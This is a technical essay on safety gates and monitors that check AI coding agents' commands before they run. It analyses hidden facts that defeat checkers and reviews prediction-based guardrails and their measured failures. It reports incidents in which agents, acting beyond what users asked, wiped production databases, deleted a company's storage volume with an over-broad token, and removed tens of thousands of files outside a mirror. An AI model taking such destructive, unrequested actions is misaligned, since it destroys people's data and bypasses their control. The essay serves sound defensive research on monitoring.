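A checker's designer can usually trade one kind of error for the other by moving a limit, as CARE's developers did when they lowered its limit from 0.15 to 0.10. But only about 40% of the extra flags were correct, the same as the share of harmful commands in the whole test, so scores between the two limits didn't help CARE pick out the harmful commands. It could only flag all the unknown programs in that range or none of them.

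Any checker has this problem, even a perfect simulation, when it can't see the fact that makes a command harmful.

### Why look-alikes get the same verdict

Let s be the state of the machine and everything connected to it. Let o(s) be everything the checker can observe, including the command's text, the conversation and any files the checker reads. The argument has four steps:

1. A command is harmless in state s₁ and harmful in state s₂.
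2. The two states look identical to the checker, so o(s₁) = o(s₂).
3. The checker's verdict depends only on what it observes, so it treats the command the same way in both states.
4. If it allows the command, it misses the harm in s₂. If it flags the command, it raises a false alarm in s₁.

None of these steps depends on how the checker works, so the argument covers text rules, language-model judges, simulations and human reviewers. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, and neither would randomizing the decision. A checker that flags the command with probability q raises a false alarm in s₁ with probability q and misses the harm in s₂ with probability 1 − q, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

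A sound analysis correctly returns "undecided" in both states, but the gate still has to decide what to do with the command. If it asks a person who can't tell the two states apart either, the same argument applies to that person.

### A thousand database resets

Prisma is a toolkit that web developers use to define and change databases. Its command `npx prisma migrate reset` deletes a database and builds an empty one in its place. The command doesn't name the database, and Prisma usually takes the address from the variable `DATABASE_URL`, which is often set in a settings file called `.env`.

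Suppose agents propose this command 1,000 times. In 995 cases the address leads to a test database that anybody can rebuild, and in five it leads to production, the live database that customers depend on. The gate can see the command but not the address:

| What the gate does | Harmful commands flagged | Harmless commands flagged | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag all | 5 | 995 | 0.5% | 100% |
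| Flag none | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% |
| Flag each with probability 20% | 1 on average | 199 on average | 0.5% on average | 20% on average |

If the gate flags commands at random, each flag is equally likely to fall on any of the thousand, so on average 0.5% of the flags are correct, however many there are. Flagging more commands raises the average recall but leaves the average precision the same.

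A larger model, a faster solver or a vote among ten judges would have the same results, because all of them would see a thousand identical commands. A new fact does help. Suppose 900 of the test databases run on the developer's own machine, and the gate flags every command it can't clear:

| What the gate can see | Commands flagged | Harmful ones among them | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
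| Only the command | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Whether the address is on the same machine | 100 | 5 | 5% | 100% |
| Which addresses are production | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

Each fact divides the look-alike commands into smaller groups. Within a group, the expected precision is the share of commands that are harmful, and the checker can vary only how much of the group it flags.

Real commands are rarely identical. A language-model judge might use the folder's name, or a remark about a deployment ten messages earlier. A better algorithm can get more out of such clues, so the argument applies only to the uncertainty that remains once the checker has used all the information available to it. But these clues are least reliable when an agent makes an honest mistake, because the agent has usually seen them too and would probably have proposed a different command if they had pointed to production.

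Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a real accident of this kind. A coding agent working in a worktree, a second working copy of a project, picked up the production database's address from a `.env` file, so its Prisma command reached that database. The agent had not looked for production credentials. Without the file, the same command would have reached a local database and done no damage.

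Prisma's own safeguard follows the "flag all" row. Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* describes a check that detects when an AI agent is running `migrate reset` and requires explicit confirmation. This is reasonable for a command that agents seldom need, but the person confirming can answer well only if they know which database the command will reach.

### 614 folders that led somewhere else

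In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted. Antipov (2026) points out in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

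The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project used for testing. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed them and deleted files in those other folders. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror. It also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server.

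The user's intention wasn't in doubt. According to 24 Канал's *Claude Code видалив 48 000 файлів користувача, а потім просто перепросив* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The harm condition could therefore be "a file outside the mirror disappears", and the outcome depended on two facts:

| | The script goes through junctions | The script removes only the junction itself |
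| --- | --- | --- |
| The mirror holds ordinary folders | No harm | No harm |
| The mirror holds junctions into the live project | Harm | No harm |

Without either fact, a sound analysis would have returned "undecided". The agent had just written the script, so the gate could have read the code and found that it follows junctions. The only fact still hidden would have been whether the mirror contained junctions. The Windows command `dir /AL /S` lists all the links below a folder and marks which ones are junctions. With that list and each junction's target, the analysis would have returned "harm in every possible state".

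A less careful analyser could easily have approved the script. If it modelled the disk as a tree in which every file has exactly one path, it would have ruled out harm because every deleted path began with the mirror's folder.

### A scratch database that wasn't

In July 2026 another developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. The database was hosted by a company called Supabase. The agent was repairing the database's structure and ran a command of this form:

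```
npx prisma migrate diff ... --shadow-database-url "$URL"
```

To compare database structures, the command may have to replay a project's migrations, the recorded steps that built its database, in a scratch copy called a shadow database. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The agent had given it the production database's address for the shadow database.

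Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the reset affected all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Prisma then began rebuilding the structure from outdated migrations. Two tables disappeared completely because those migrations had never included them. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, the incident happened on 28 July, and the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

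People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes running the same kind of command against a production database with 66 applied migrations and ending up with no tables.

In July, the address was visible, but the database behind it was not. With a correct command specification, the analysis would have found that the command deletes everything at that address, which is a must result. That deletion is harmful only if the database isn't disposable, so the verdict would have been "undecided". The gate could have resolved this by comparing the address with the one the project normally uses, since Prisma's documentation warns that using the same value for both might delete all the data. That comparison can fail if one database has two addresses. Counting the tables is safer, because a scratch database would not normally hold 22 tables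 of users and reviews.

All of this depends on having the right specification. On 17 July Prisma (2026) extended its check for AI agents to a second command, `db push --accept-data-loss`. The loss eleven days later came through `migrate diff`, which the check didn't cover. A checker that relied on the command's name would also have let it through, because `diff` suggests a harmless comparison.

### The PocketOS volume

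In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and kept its production data with Railway, a hosting provider. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor code editor, was working in staging, a separate environment for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. In an unrelated file, it found an access token that Crane had created for managing domain names, and it used the token to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The deletion took nine seconds.

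Railway's side of the story comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Deleting a volume on Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, during which the user could undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface was immediate. At least four facts therefore affected how bad the outcome would be:

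| Fact | What was true | Could the gate have read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the volume was for | Production | Probably, by asking Railway |
| What the token allowed | Everything in the account | Not from the token itself |
| Whether the user could undo the deletion | No | Perhaps, from documentation or a test |
| Whether any backup would survive | Yes, but only Railway could reach it | No |

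If the harm condition is "customers lose access to production data", only the first three facts matter, and the harm occurs only if all three are unfavourable. By Kleene's table for "and", one favourable fact rules out this harm. For example, a token limited to staging would have made the request fail. With none of the three facts known, a sound analysis would have returned "undecided". If the gate had looked up all three, the verdict would have been "harm in every possible state".

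Permanent loss was harder to predict. Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so Crane reasonably concluded they were gone and restored a three-month-old copy. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) likewise records the loss of all backups. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told Crane whether recovery was possible. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that PocketOS got its data back two days after the incident. No checker on Crane's side could have determined in advance whether the data would be recoverable.

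Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment. Abdelwahab accepts that the process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Either way, the person who created the token didn't know its reach, so Crane might well have approved a request for "use of the domain token".

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since a model writes such explanations afterward, but it does identify what the agent needed to look up.

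A much simpler gate, one that requires the user's approval for every `volumeDelete` request, could also have prevented this accident. Crane hadn't asked for any deletion and would presumably have refused. Agents rarely need to delete storage volumes, so this gate would interrupt users very little, even if most of its flags were false alarms. The same approach would interrupt them far more for `rm -r`, because agents delete folders all the time.

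In all three incidents, the agent appears to have relied on what something was supposed to be: a folder inside the mirror, a shadow database, a volume for staging. A checker that assumes the usual meaning of such labels when information is missing will tend to be wrong in the same cases as the agent, which are the cases where a check is needed most.

### Where facts hide

Hidden facts differ in why the gate can't see them, and so in whether looking would help:

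| Kind of hidden fact | Example | Can the gate read it in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aliases | Two paths lead to the same file | Usually, for local files |
| Credentials and their reach | A token for domain names can delete databases | Only if the service reports it |
| Remote services | A deletion is immediate or delayed | Partly, from documentation or tests |
| Other processes | A scheduled job is about to overwrite a file | Partly, and the answer can soon be out of date |
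| Later events | Somebody will need the file next month | No |

**Aliases** are different names for the same thing. Junctions create them, and so did the mount that put Drummond's `/home` inside an old system. Two database addresses can also be aliases. If the analyser has no information about where paths lead, three paths can refer to the same or different places in 5 ways, and ten paths in 115,975 ways. A sound analyser then has to assume that changing one path may change any of the others. But on a local disk it can look up where each of the ten paths leads, which reduces the 115,975 possibilities to one.

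**Credentials** are harder because a token is typically just a string of characters, so reading the file that contains it doesn't show what the token can do. The gate could send the service a harmless request, such as listing the projects the token can access. If a production project appeared in the list, the token would reach beyond staging, although it might only be able to read there.

The behaviour of remote services can change without anything changing on the user's machine. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway began delaying deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made on its website. A request identical to the one that caused an outage on 24 April could be undone if sent a week later. A command specification written for the interface before the change would now overstate the harm. One based on the website at that time would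 have wrongly implied that the agent's deletion could be undone.

**Other processes** can make a harmless command harmful. Suppose an agent has scheduled a job that runs `git reset --hard` every ten minutes to keep a project in sync with a server. If the agent then edits a tracked file, the job will discard the edit within ten minutes. Listing the scheduled jobs would reveal this one, but not a colleague's program on another computer that writes to the same shared folder.

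No checker has information about **later events**. Whether deleting an old folder does harm may depend on whether somebody wants it next month. The practical response is to change the action instead of the checker. Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't help the gate identify which volume is production, but it lets the user undo a deletion whether or not the volume was production. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, which the checker can't predict either.

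### How unknowns multiply over a session

An agent that wants to be careful might back up a database before resetting it:

```
pg_dump "$DATABASE_URL" > backup.sql
npx prisma migrate reset
psql "$DATABASE_URL" < backup.sql
```

Here `pg_dump` copies a database into a file, and `psql` loads the copy back. Suppose the harm condition is that production data is gone and no complete copy exists. After the second line, the answer depends on three facts:

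- whether the reset reaches production
- whether `pg_dump` finished properly
- whether both commands used the same address, since Prisma may read it from a different `.env` file

Three yes-or-no facts give eight combinations. Three of these are harmful because the reset reaches production and the backup is incomplete, comes from another database, or both. Each further unknown fact doubles the number of combinations, so ten facts give 1,024. Checking that `backup.sql` exists doesn't show that the backup worked, because the shell creates the empty file before `pg_dump` runs. If `pg_dump` fails, the reset still runs, because the second line doesn't depend on the first succeeding.

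Uncertainty also spreads to later commands that would otherwise be harmless. Suppose the next command is a routine backup that overwrites yesterday's file. This replaces an old copy with a new one if the database is intact, but destroys the last good copy if the reset has emptied production. An analyser that couldn't determine whether the reset was harmful can't determine whether the backup is either, even though it models the backup exactly.

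Even if unknowns didn't spread, long sessions would soon run into one. If each command independently has a 5% chance of depending on a hidden fact, the chance that a session of n commands contains no such command is 0.95ⁿ. This is about 49% after 14 commands and 8% after 50. The 5% is invented, and the earlier estimate of two unknown programs in every ten commands would make these chances much lower. A gate that checks the machine again before each command can stop much of the spread, if it can read the facts it needs.

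### How optimism turns false alarms into misses

An analyser can avoid all these undecided verdicts by making optimistic assumptions, which remove some of the states it considers possible. SaSh, for instance, assumes that a command succeeds unless the script branches on the result. If an analyser applied this rule to the backup example, it would assume that `pg_dump` finished. If it also assumed that both commands used the same address, a complete copy would exist in every remaining state, and the analyser would rule out harm without determining which database the reset reaches.

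Those assumptions are usually true, so they prevent many false alarms. When they are false, the gate approves commands that destroy production data. It can't prevent the false alarms without also approving those commands, because it can't distinguish the two cases.

For the database resets, a checker either raises 995 false alarms or misses five harmful commands. The optimistic checker makes fewer errors, since it is right 99.5% of the time, but it can easily waste more time. Using the invented figures from the previous section, asking about all 1,000 commands takes 1,000 minutes, while five lost weeks of work come to 12,000 minutes. With these figures, the optimistic checker saves time only if each lost database sets work back by less than 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. The comparison assumes that the person answers correctly, which requires knowing the address.

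Optimistic assumptions also accumulate. If an analysis of a long session relies on 50 independent assumptions and each is right 99% of the time, all 50 are right in only about 61% of sessions. Most wrong assumptions will be harmless, but the verdict doesn't show how many assumptions it relies on.

An analyser could instead attach its assumptions to the verdict. For the backup example, it would return "harmless if `backup.sql` is complete and comes from the database that the reset will delete". The analyser still cannot see whether these conditions hold, but they give the gate a short list of what to check before the reset runs.

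## Can a language model predict the outcome instead?

Language models are trained on manuals, source code and records of what commands did, so they can often guess the effect of a program that has no command specification. A gate can give a model the current state, the proposed action and the safety policy, and prompt it to describe the likely result. Most language-model judges assess the command without this step. For `python fix.py`, an analyser without a specification has to return "undecided", but a model that receives the script can usually list the files the script will probably change.

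### From ToolEmu to SafePred

ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, used this ability to test agents. GPT-4 simulated 36 tools, so the researchers could watch agents make dangerous mistakes without building the tools or harming anybody. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would be valid in the real world. That rate is good for testing, because researchers can discard the invalid failures. But ToolEmu could invent the files and accounts a test needed, whereas a gate has to predict what will happen to real ones.

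Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, turned the simulator into a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In their motivating example, an agent upgrades the system's own copy of Python to get a project running. The upgrade solves the immediate problem but breaks the package manager and other services that need the old version. SafePred checks a proposed action in four steps:

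1. A language model receives a text outline of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety policies.
2. It describes what the screen will show next. It also describes the longer-term effect, such as whether the action creates an obstacle that nobody can undo.
3. It lists the policies that this outcome would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
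4. If the score is above a limit, SafePred holds the action back and gives the agent the predicted risks, and the agent revises its plan and tries again.

The model doesn't predict the rest of the session step by step. Chen and colleagues consider such forecasts unreliable because an attacker can interfere or the environment can change at any stage.

With SafePred, an agent based on GPT-4o followed the policies in 97.6% of tasks on WASP, a set of web tasks with planted instructions, up from 54.8%. Its task success rose from 63.1% to 97.6%. On OS-Harm, which covers desktop programs, compliance rose from 87% to 99% and task success from 22% to 35%. Safety checks don't usually help an agent finish its work, but SafePred gives advice with each refusal, which probably explains the higher task success.

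The evidence on delayed harm, SafePred's main purpose, is much thinner. The percentages fit a set of 100 OS-Harm tasks, 44 of which carry long-term risks. The agent complied with the policies on 41 of those 44 without any check, and on all 44 with SafePred. A generic safety prompt also achieved 44, although the agent then completed only one task. (The paper gives SafePred's success rate on the 44 tasks as 35%, which is its figure for all 100. Its other results imply 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a check.)

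Chen and colleagues also used recorded actions from WASP to compare SafePred with checkers that don't predict outcomes. SafePred labelled 90.6% of actions correctly and flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. A model that only classifies text against a written policy labelled 89.4% correctly and flagged 2.5% of the safe ones. Predicting the outcome first therefore made little difference to how well the checker told safe actions from unsafe ones, at least for planted instructions, where the danger is often visible in the action.

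### Predicting without words

A world model is a program that predicts how an action will change the environment. SafePred uses a general-purpose language model as its world model. Qwen-AgentWorld (2026) is a language model built specifically as a world model, mainly for simulating environments and training agents rather than guarding them.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written description with numbers. A language model converts each action and observation into a list of numbers, and a small neural network keeps a running summary of the session. When the agent proposes an action, the network computes what the summary would become and derives two scores from it. One estimates whether the action does harm, and the other whether the session resembles the lead-up to harm. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create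 a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose the file.

DreamGuard took about 25 milliseconds per check, while SafePred took 7 to 19 seconds in the same tests. On SafetyDrift, a test of slowly building risks, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and falsely flagged 3.7% of safe ones. On average, it intervened 3.6 actions before the first hazardous one. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, in which case the 3.7% would reflect a single falsely flagged run.

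One of its experiments gives better evidence that prediction helps. Lin and colleagues had DreamGuard score the current summary instead of the predicted one. On a set of security tasks, it still caught about as many unsafe runs (76.1%, compared with 77.2%), but its false-positive rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, SafePred caught only 15% to 38% of unsafe runs across four benchmarks. These results aren't directly comparable with Chen and colleagues', because Lin and colleagues measured whether a checker flags a recorded run, while Chen and colleagues measured whether a live agent ended up following the rules. SafePred was also designed for screens, and most of the four benchmarks involve calling tools.

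DreamGuard is fast, but it produces only a score and doesn't describe what the command would do, so a permission prompt based on it couldn't warn the user that "this deletes every folder on the machine".

### Does prediction make agents safer?

SafePred and similar systems combine a prediction, a gate that can block actions, and advice to the agent. Any of these could be responsible for the results. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, separated them in a diagnostic study. They ran agents in three settings:

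- **None:** the agent acts without a predictor.
- **Optional:** the agent can ask a predictor about an action, then do as it likes.
- **Enforced:** the predictor checks each eligible action, and a gate blocks those it rates as too risky and sends them back for revision.

Four models served as agents, and each normally acted as its own predictor. One environment, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with rules about which tools and data the agent may use. The other, IS-Bench, simulates household chores. The results for the digital workflows, which are closer to a command gate's work, are scores from 0 to 100:

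| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: enforced | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: enforced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

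Optional predictions made two agents slightly less safe and two slightly safer. Enforced predictions made all four safer, by between 3 and 10 points, so the paper's title is slightly too negative about them for digital work. But GLM's task completion fell by more than 8 points and GPT-5.6-Terra's by almost 5.

The household results are much worse. With enforced predictions, the share of runs that finished the task with confirmed safety rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents, most of all for GLM, from 28.3% to 21.2%. Task success, ignoring safety, fell by about 4 points for every agent except Qwen, where it stayed the same.

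Enforced prediction is also expensive because it uses many more tokens, the short pieces of text that providers usually charge for. On the digital workflows, it raised the average from about 135,000 tokens per task to 850,000, a 6.3-fold increase. On the household tasks, the increase was 3.2-fold. Each check sends the history and the policies to the predictor again, and each blocked action leads to a revision and another check.

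With Qwen as the agent, enforced prediction improved safety by 8 points when Qwen checked itself, but by only 3 to 4 points when Gemini or DeepSeek was the predictor.

The optional setting probably failed partly because agents seldom used the predictor well. They consulted it in 25% to 47% of digital tasks. They changed their next action afterward around 90% of the time, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%. In some recorded sessions, agents treated a forecast of zero risk as confirmation of what they had already decided to do.

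Zhao and colleagues gave seven predictors the first part of recorded sessions and asked whether a particular later action would break a rule. The predictors looked up to six actions ahead in the digital workflows and three in the household tasks. Beyond the first action, several predictors' recall (the share of rule-breaking actions they flagged) dropped sharply, while their accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can stay high when recall falls because most actions break no rule. If 10 actions in 100 break a rule, a predictor that never flags anything is 90% accurate with a recall of zero.

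Predicting six actions ahead requires guessing which actions the agent will take as well as what each one will do. A gate that checks every command just before it runs can avoid much of this problem, because it mainly needs to predict the effects of that one command. It still needs to predict further ahead in cases like the Python upgrade, where the damage appears later, but simulating the upgrade's effects would be enough there, without guessing the agent's later choices.

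**Does the content of the prediction matter?** Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions in the enforced setting. These are Qwen's results:

| Prediction given to the agent and gate | Safety | Completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgment reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of running the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

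Qwen was safer with an unrelated explanation than with the real one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains don't require agents to make proper use of the predictions. That is right about the explanations, but replacing an explanation didn't change the predictor's original risk judgment, so the gate could still block actions the predictor had rated as risky. The agent didn't learn why an action was blocked, which makes it harder to find another way and fits the fall in completion.

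Only the reversed predictions changed the judgment itself, and the agent then completed very little. Reversal gave Gemini a perfect safety score of 100 but a completion score of 4.7. An agent that can hardly act breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score. The unrelated text lowered Gemini's safety score, so it didn't help every model either.

### What does a stated risk promise?

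A predictor typically describes one likely outcome. Given `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, a language model might well predict that the command will empty the build folder, because similar commands nearly always do. But if `DIR` is empty, the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and targets the whole filesystem. An analyser that can't determine whether `DIR` is empty accounts for both outcomes. The SafeCommit results showed that acting on the most plausible outcome alone is risky.

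Asking the model for a probability as well could bring the unlikely outcome back in. But the number promises something different from a verdict:

| | "The risk of harm is 1%" | "Harm ruled out" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning | About 1 in 100 commands with this rating do harm | No state considered possible leads to harm |
| Applies to | A group of commands | This command |
| Relies on | Future commands resembling past ones | Correct command specifications and a starting description that covers the real machine |
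| When a deciding fact is hidden | The number averages over the possibilities | The verdict becomes "undecided" |
| Typical failure | The rating is too low for an unusual case | A specification leaves out an effect |

A forecaster is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen, but calibration alone doesn't make it useful. In the earlier example of a thousand identical database resets, five of which reach production, a model that rates every reset at 0.5% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which five to stop. Its estimate is still more informative than "undecided", because a gate can weigh the risk against the cost of asking. With the invented costs used earlier, the gate should ask about any command rated above 0.04%.

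The scores in current systems aren't calibrated probabilities, and they can be unstable. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household sessions, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip, and the gate blocked it. The predictor advised switching off the strip first, but the simulator didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, with the strip still live, the predictor rated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, on the grounds that careful pouring could manage the hazard. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

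Calibrating such scores requires records of what happened after many commands with each rating. Checking a rating of 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 commands with known outcomes. When the gate blocks a command, nobody sees whether it would have done harm, so people would have to label those commands or run them in a copy of the system. An attacker can also look for harmful commands that the model rates as safe, so calibration on ordinary mistakes is weak evidence of how accurate the scores are under attack.

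DreamGuard uses a simpler kind of calibration that needs only safe runs. Lin and colleagues take the highest score from each of n safe runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and set the limit at number k in the list:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

Here α is the acceptable share of safe runs flagged, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 safe runs and α = 5%, k is 95, so the limit is the 95th-lowest score. A new safe run is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its score exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. This holds even if the underlying model is poor, but only if the new run comes from the same source as the other 99. It also covers only false alarms, so a model that scored runs at random would still meet the 5% target while missing most harmful runs.

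Lin and colleagues calibrated DreamGuard on SafetyDrift and kept the same limits for three other benchmarks. The false-positive rate was 3.7% on SafetyDrift and 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on the others. They suggest recalibrating with data from wherever the system is deployed. For a command gate, that would mean collecting safe sessions from similar users and projects, and probably again whenever the agent changes.

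### Learning the odds from past runs

Another way to estimate a probability is to count what an agent has done before. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, originally called Pro2Guard, that does this. It represents each state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, and counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on 31 of those times, a probability of 16.8%.

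The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is working in a folder that has no backup. At each step it keeps working with probability 90%, finishes safely with probability 9%, and deletes the user's data with probability 1%. If r is the chance that it eventually deletes the data, then

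r = 0.01 + 0.9r

so r is 10%, ten times the risk at any single step. ProbGuard steps in when the chance of staying safe falls below a limit. It can stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions.

Wang and colleagues also give a guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the calculated probability is within a chosen error ε of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. This requires three things:

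- The agent's next move depends only on the listed facts, not on anything else in its history.
- The recorded runs represent how the agent will behave in use.
- The records contain enough visits to every state.

The last condition can be very hard to meet. By their formula, keeping the error within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence for each state takes up to about 1,300 visits per state in the easiest case. That number grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in single moves can distort the long-run result. For self-driving cars, one of the two areas they tested, this factor is between 10 million and 100 million. A weaker guarantee needs far fewer samples, but Wang and colleagues collected only 30 runs per driving scenario and state that this is too few for formal certification.

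The driving and household results are therefore ordinary test results, without the guarantee. In the driving scenarios, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a setting with no false alarms. In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings in the prompt cut unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

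For a command gate, the choice of facts would matter most. If the list leaves out whether a database is in production, the chain gives every database reset the same average risk, as would any other checker without that fact. The counts also describe one agent's behavior, so they can go out of date when a company releases a new model, even if `rm` still works the same way.

### Bounding the risk without assuming independence

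Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the idea of covering every possibility but add probabilities. Their monitor starts from uncertain facts, each with a range of probabilities, and applies fixed rules for how commands pass information along, instead of predicting effects with a language model. It then calculates the highest probability of a policy violation consistent with those ranges.

In their example, an agent uses a tool to remove any sensitive data from `a.txt`, combines the result with `b.txt`, and sends the combined file to an outside company. `a.txt` has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, `b.txt` has a 20% chance, and the tool has a 10% chance of failing. Sensitive data leaks if `b.txt` contains any, or if `a.txt` does and the tool fails.

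If the three facts are independent, the second route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and the total risk is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%

But the facts may be connected. The tool might fail only on the kind of data that `a.txt` contains. Two rules hold whatever the connection:

- P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B).
- P(A or B) is at most P(A) + P(B).

The second route then has a probability of at most 10%, and the total risk is at most 30%. If the policy blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, the monitor blocks this transfer, while a monitor that assumed independence would let it through. The difference can be far larger if the agent runs the same removal tool twice. If the runs were independent, both would fail only 1% of the time, but the second run may miss exactly what the first one missed, which leaves the risk at 10%.

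Finding the exact maximum requires considering every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. This allows some sets of values that no real probability distribution could produce, so the answer may be too high but never too low. Abstract interpretation gives up precision in the same way when it replaces a set of states with a larger one that is easier to describe.

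The method would suit the earlier backup example, although the researchers haven't applied it to deletion. Suppose the probability is at most 0.5% that the reset reaches production, 2% that the backup is incomplete, and 1% that the backup comes from the wrong database. The data is lost only if the reset reaches production and the backup has at least one of these problems. If the three events are independent, the risk is at most about 0.015%, which is below the 0.04% at which the gate should ask. Without that assumption, the risk could be as high as 0.5%, so the gate should ask. The higher figure is the sensible one here because one stray `.env` file could easily cause both the wrong reset and the wrong backup.

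This bound is only as reliable as the numbers used to compute it. To estimate a tool's failure rate, Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend testing it on examples with known answers and using the upper end of a confidence interval. If a tool never fails in 100 tests, its true failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence. They also assume that attackers can't make the tool fail more often, which is a strong assumption for a tool that reads text from the internet.

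Their tests on recorded terminal and tool-using sessions checked whether the calculation was correct, not whether it would stop real leaks. They generated the input probabilities at random and compared each result with the exact maximum. On the terminal sessions, their method never allowed an action whose exact maximum risk was above the limit, and it blocked no action unnecessarily. A method that assumed independence allowed between 4% and 17% of the actions it should have blocked, depending on the limit. The new method took 0.2 seconds on average, but the researchers left out sessions with more than 12 facts and rules because the exact answer would have taken too long to compute.

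In long sessions, the bound can rise until it is useless. If an agent combines ten files and each has a 10% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive could be as high as 100%, compared with 65% if the files are independent. The gate would then block the transfer or ask a person, much as it would for an "undecided" verdict. Someone could lower the bound by establishing how the files are related or by checking some of them.

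The method also needs a rule for how each command handles data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to work out some of these rules by hand even for simple sessions, such as when `xargs` started another program. They think it is impossible to model in advance the Python and shell scripts that agents write as they go.

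## What can be settled by looking first, or by a trial run in a copy?

When neither an analyser nor a language model can determine what a command will do, the gate can sometimes find out by looking up a missing fact before the command runs, or by running the command in a disposable copy and examining what changed.

### Choosing what to look up

Many missing facts need only a quick, read-only check:

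| Missing fact | A check | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where a link leads | `readlink -f latest` | Whether it will still lead there when the command runs |
| What a wildcard matches | `printf '%s\n' *.txt` | What the files contain |
| Which database a command will reach | Read `DATABASE_URL` and any `.env` file that can set it | Whether the database is disposable |
| Which account a cloud credential belongs to | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | What the credential allows |

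If several facts are missing, the gate should start with the check that is most likely to settle the verdict. An answer settles the verdict if it either rules harm out or makes it certain. If P(a) is the probability of getting answer a, a check's score is

score = sum of P(a) over the answers a that settle the verdict

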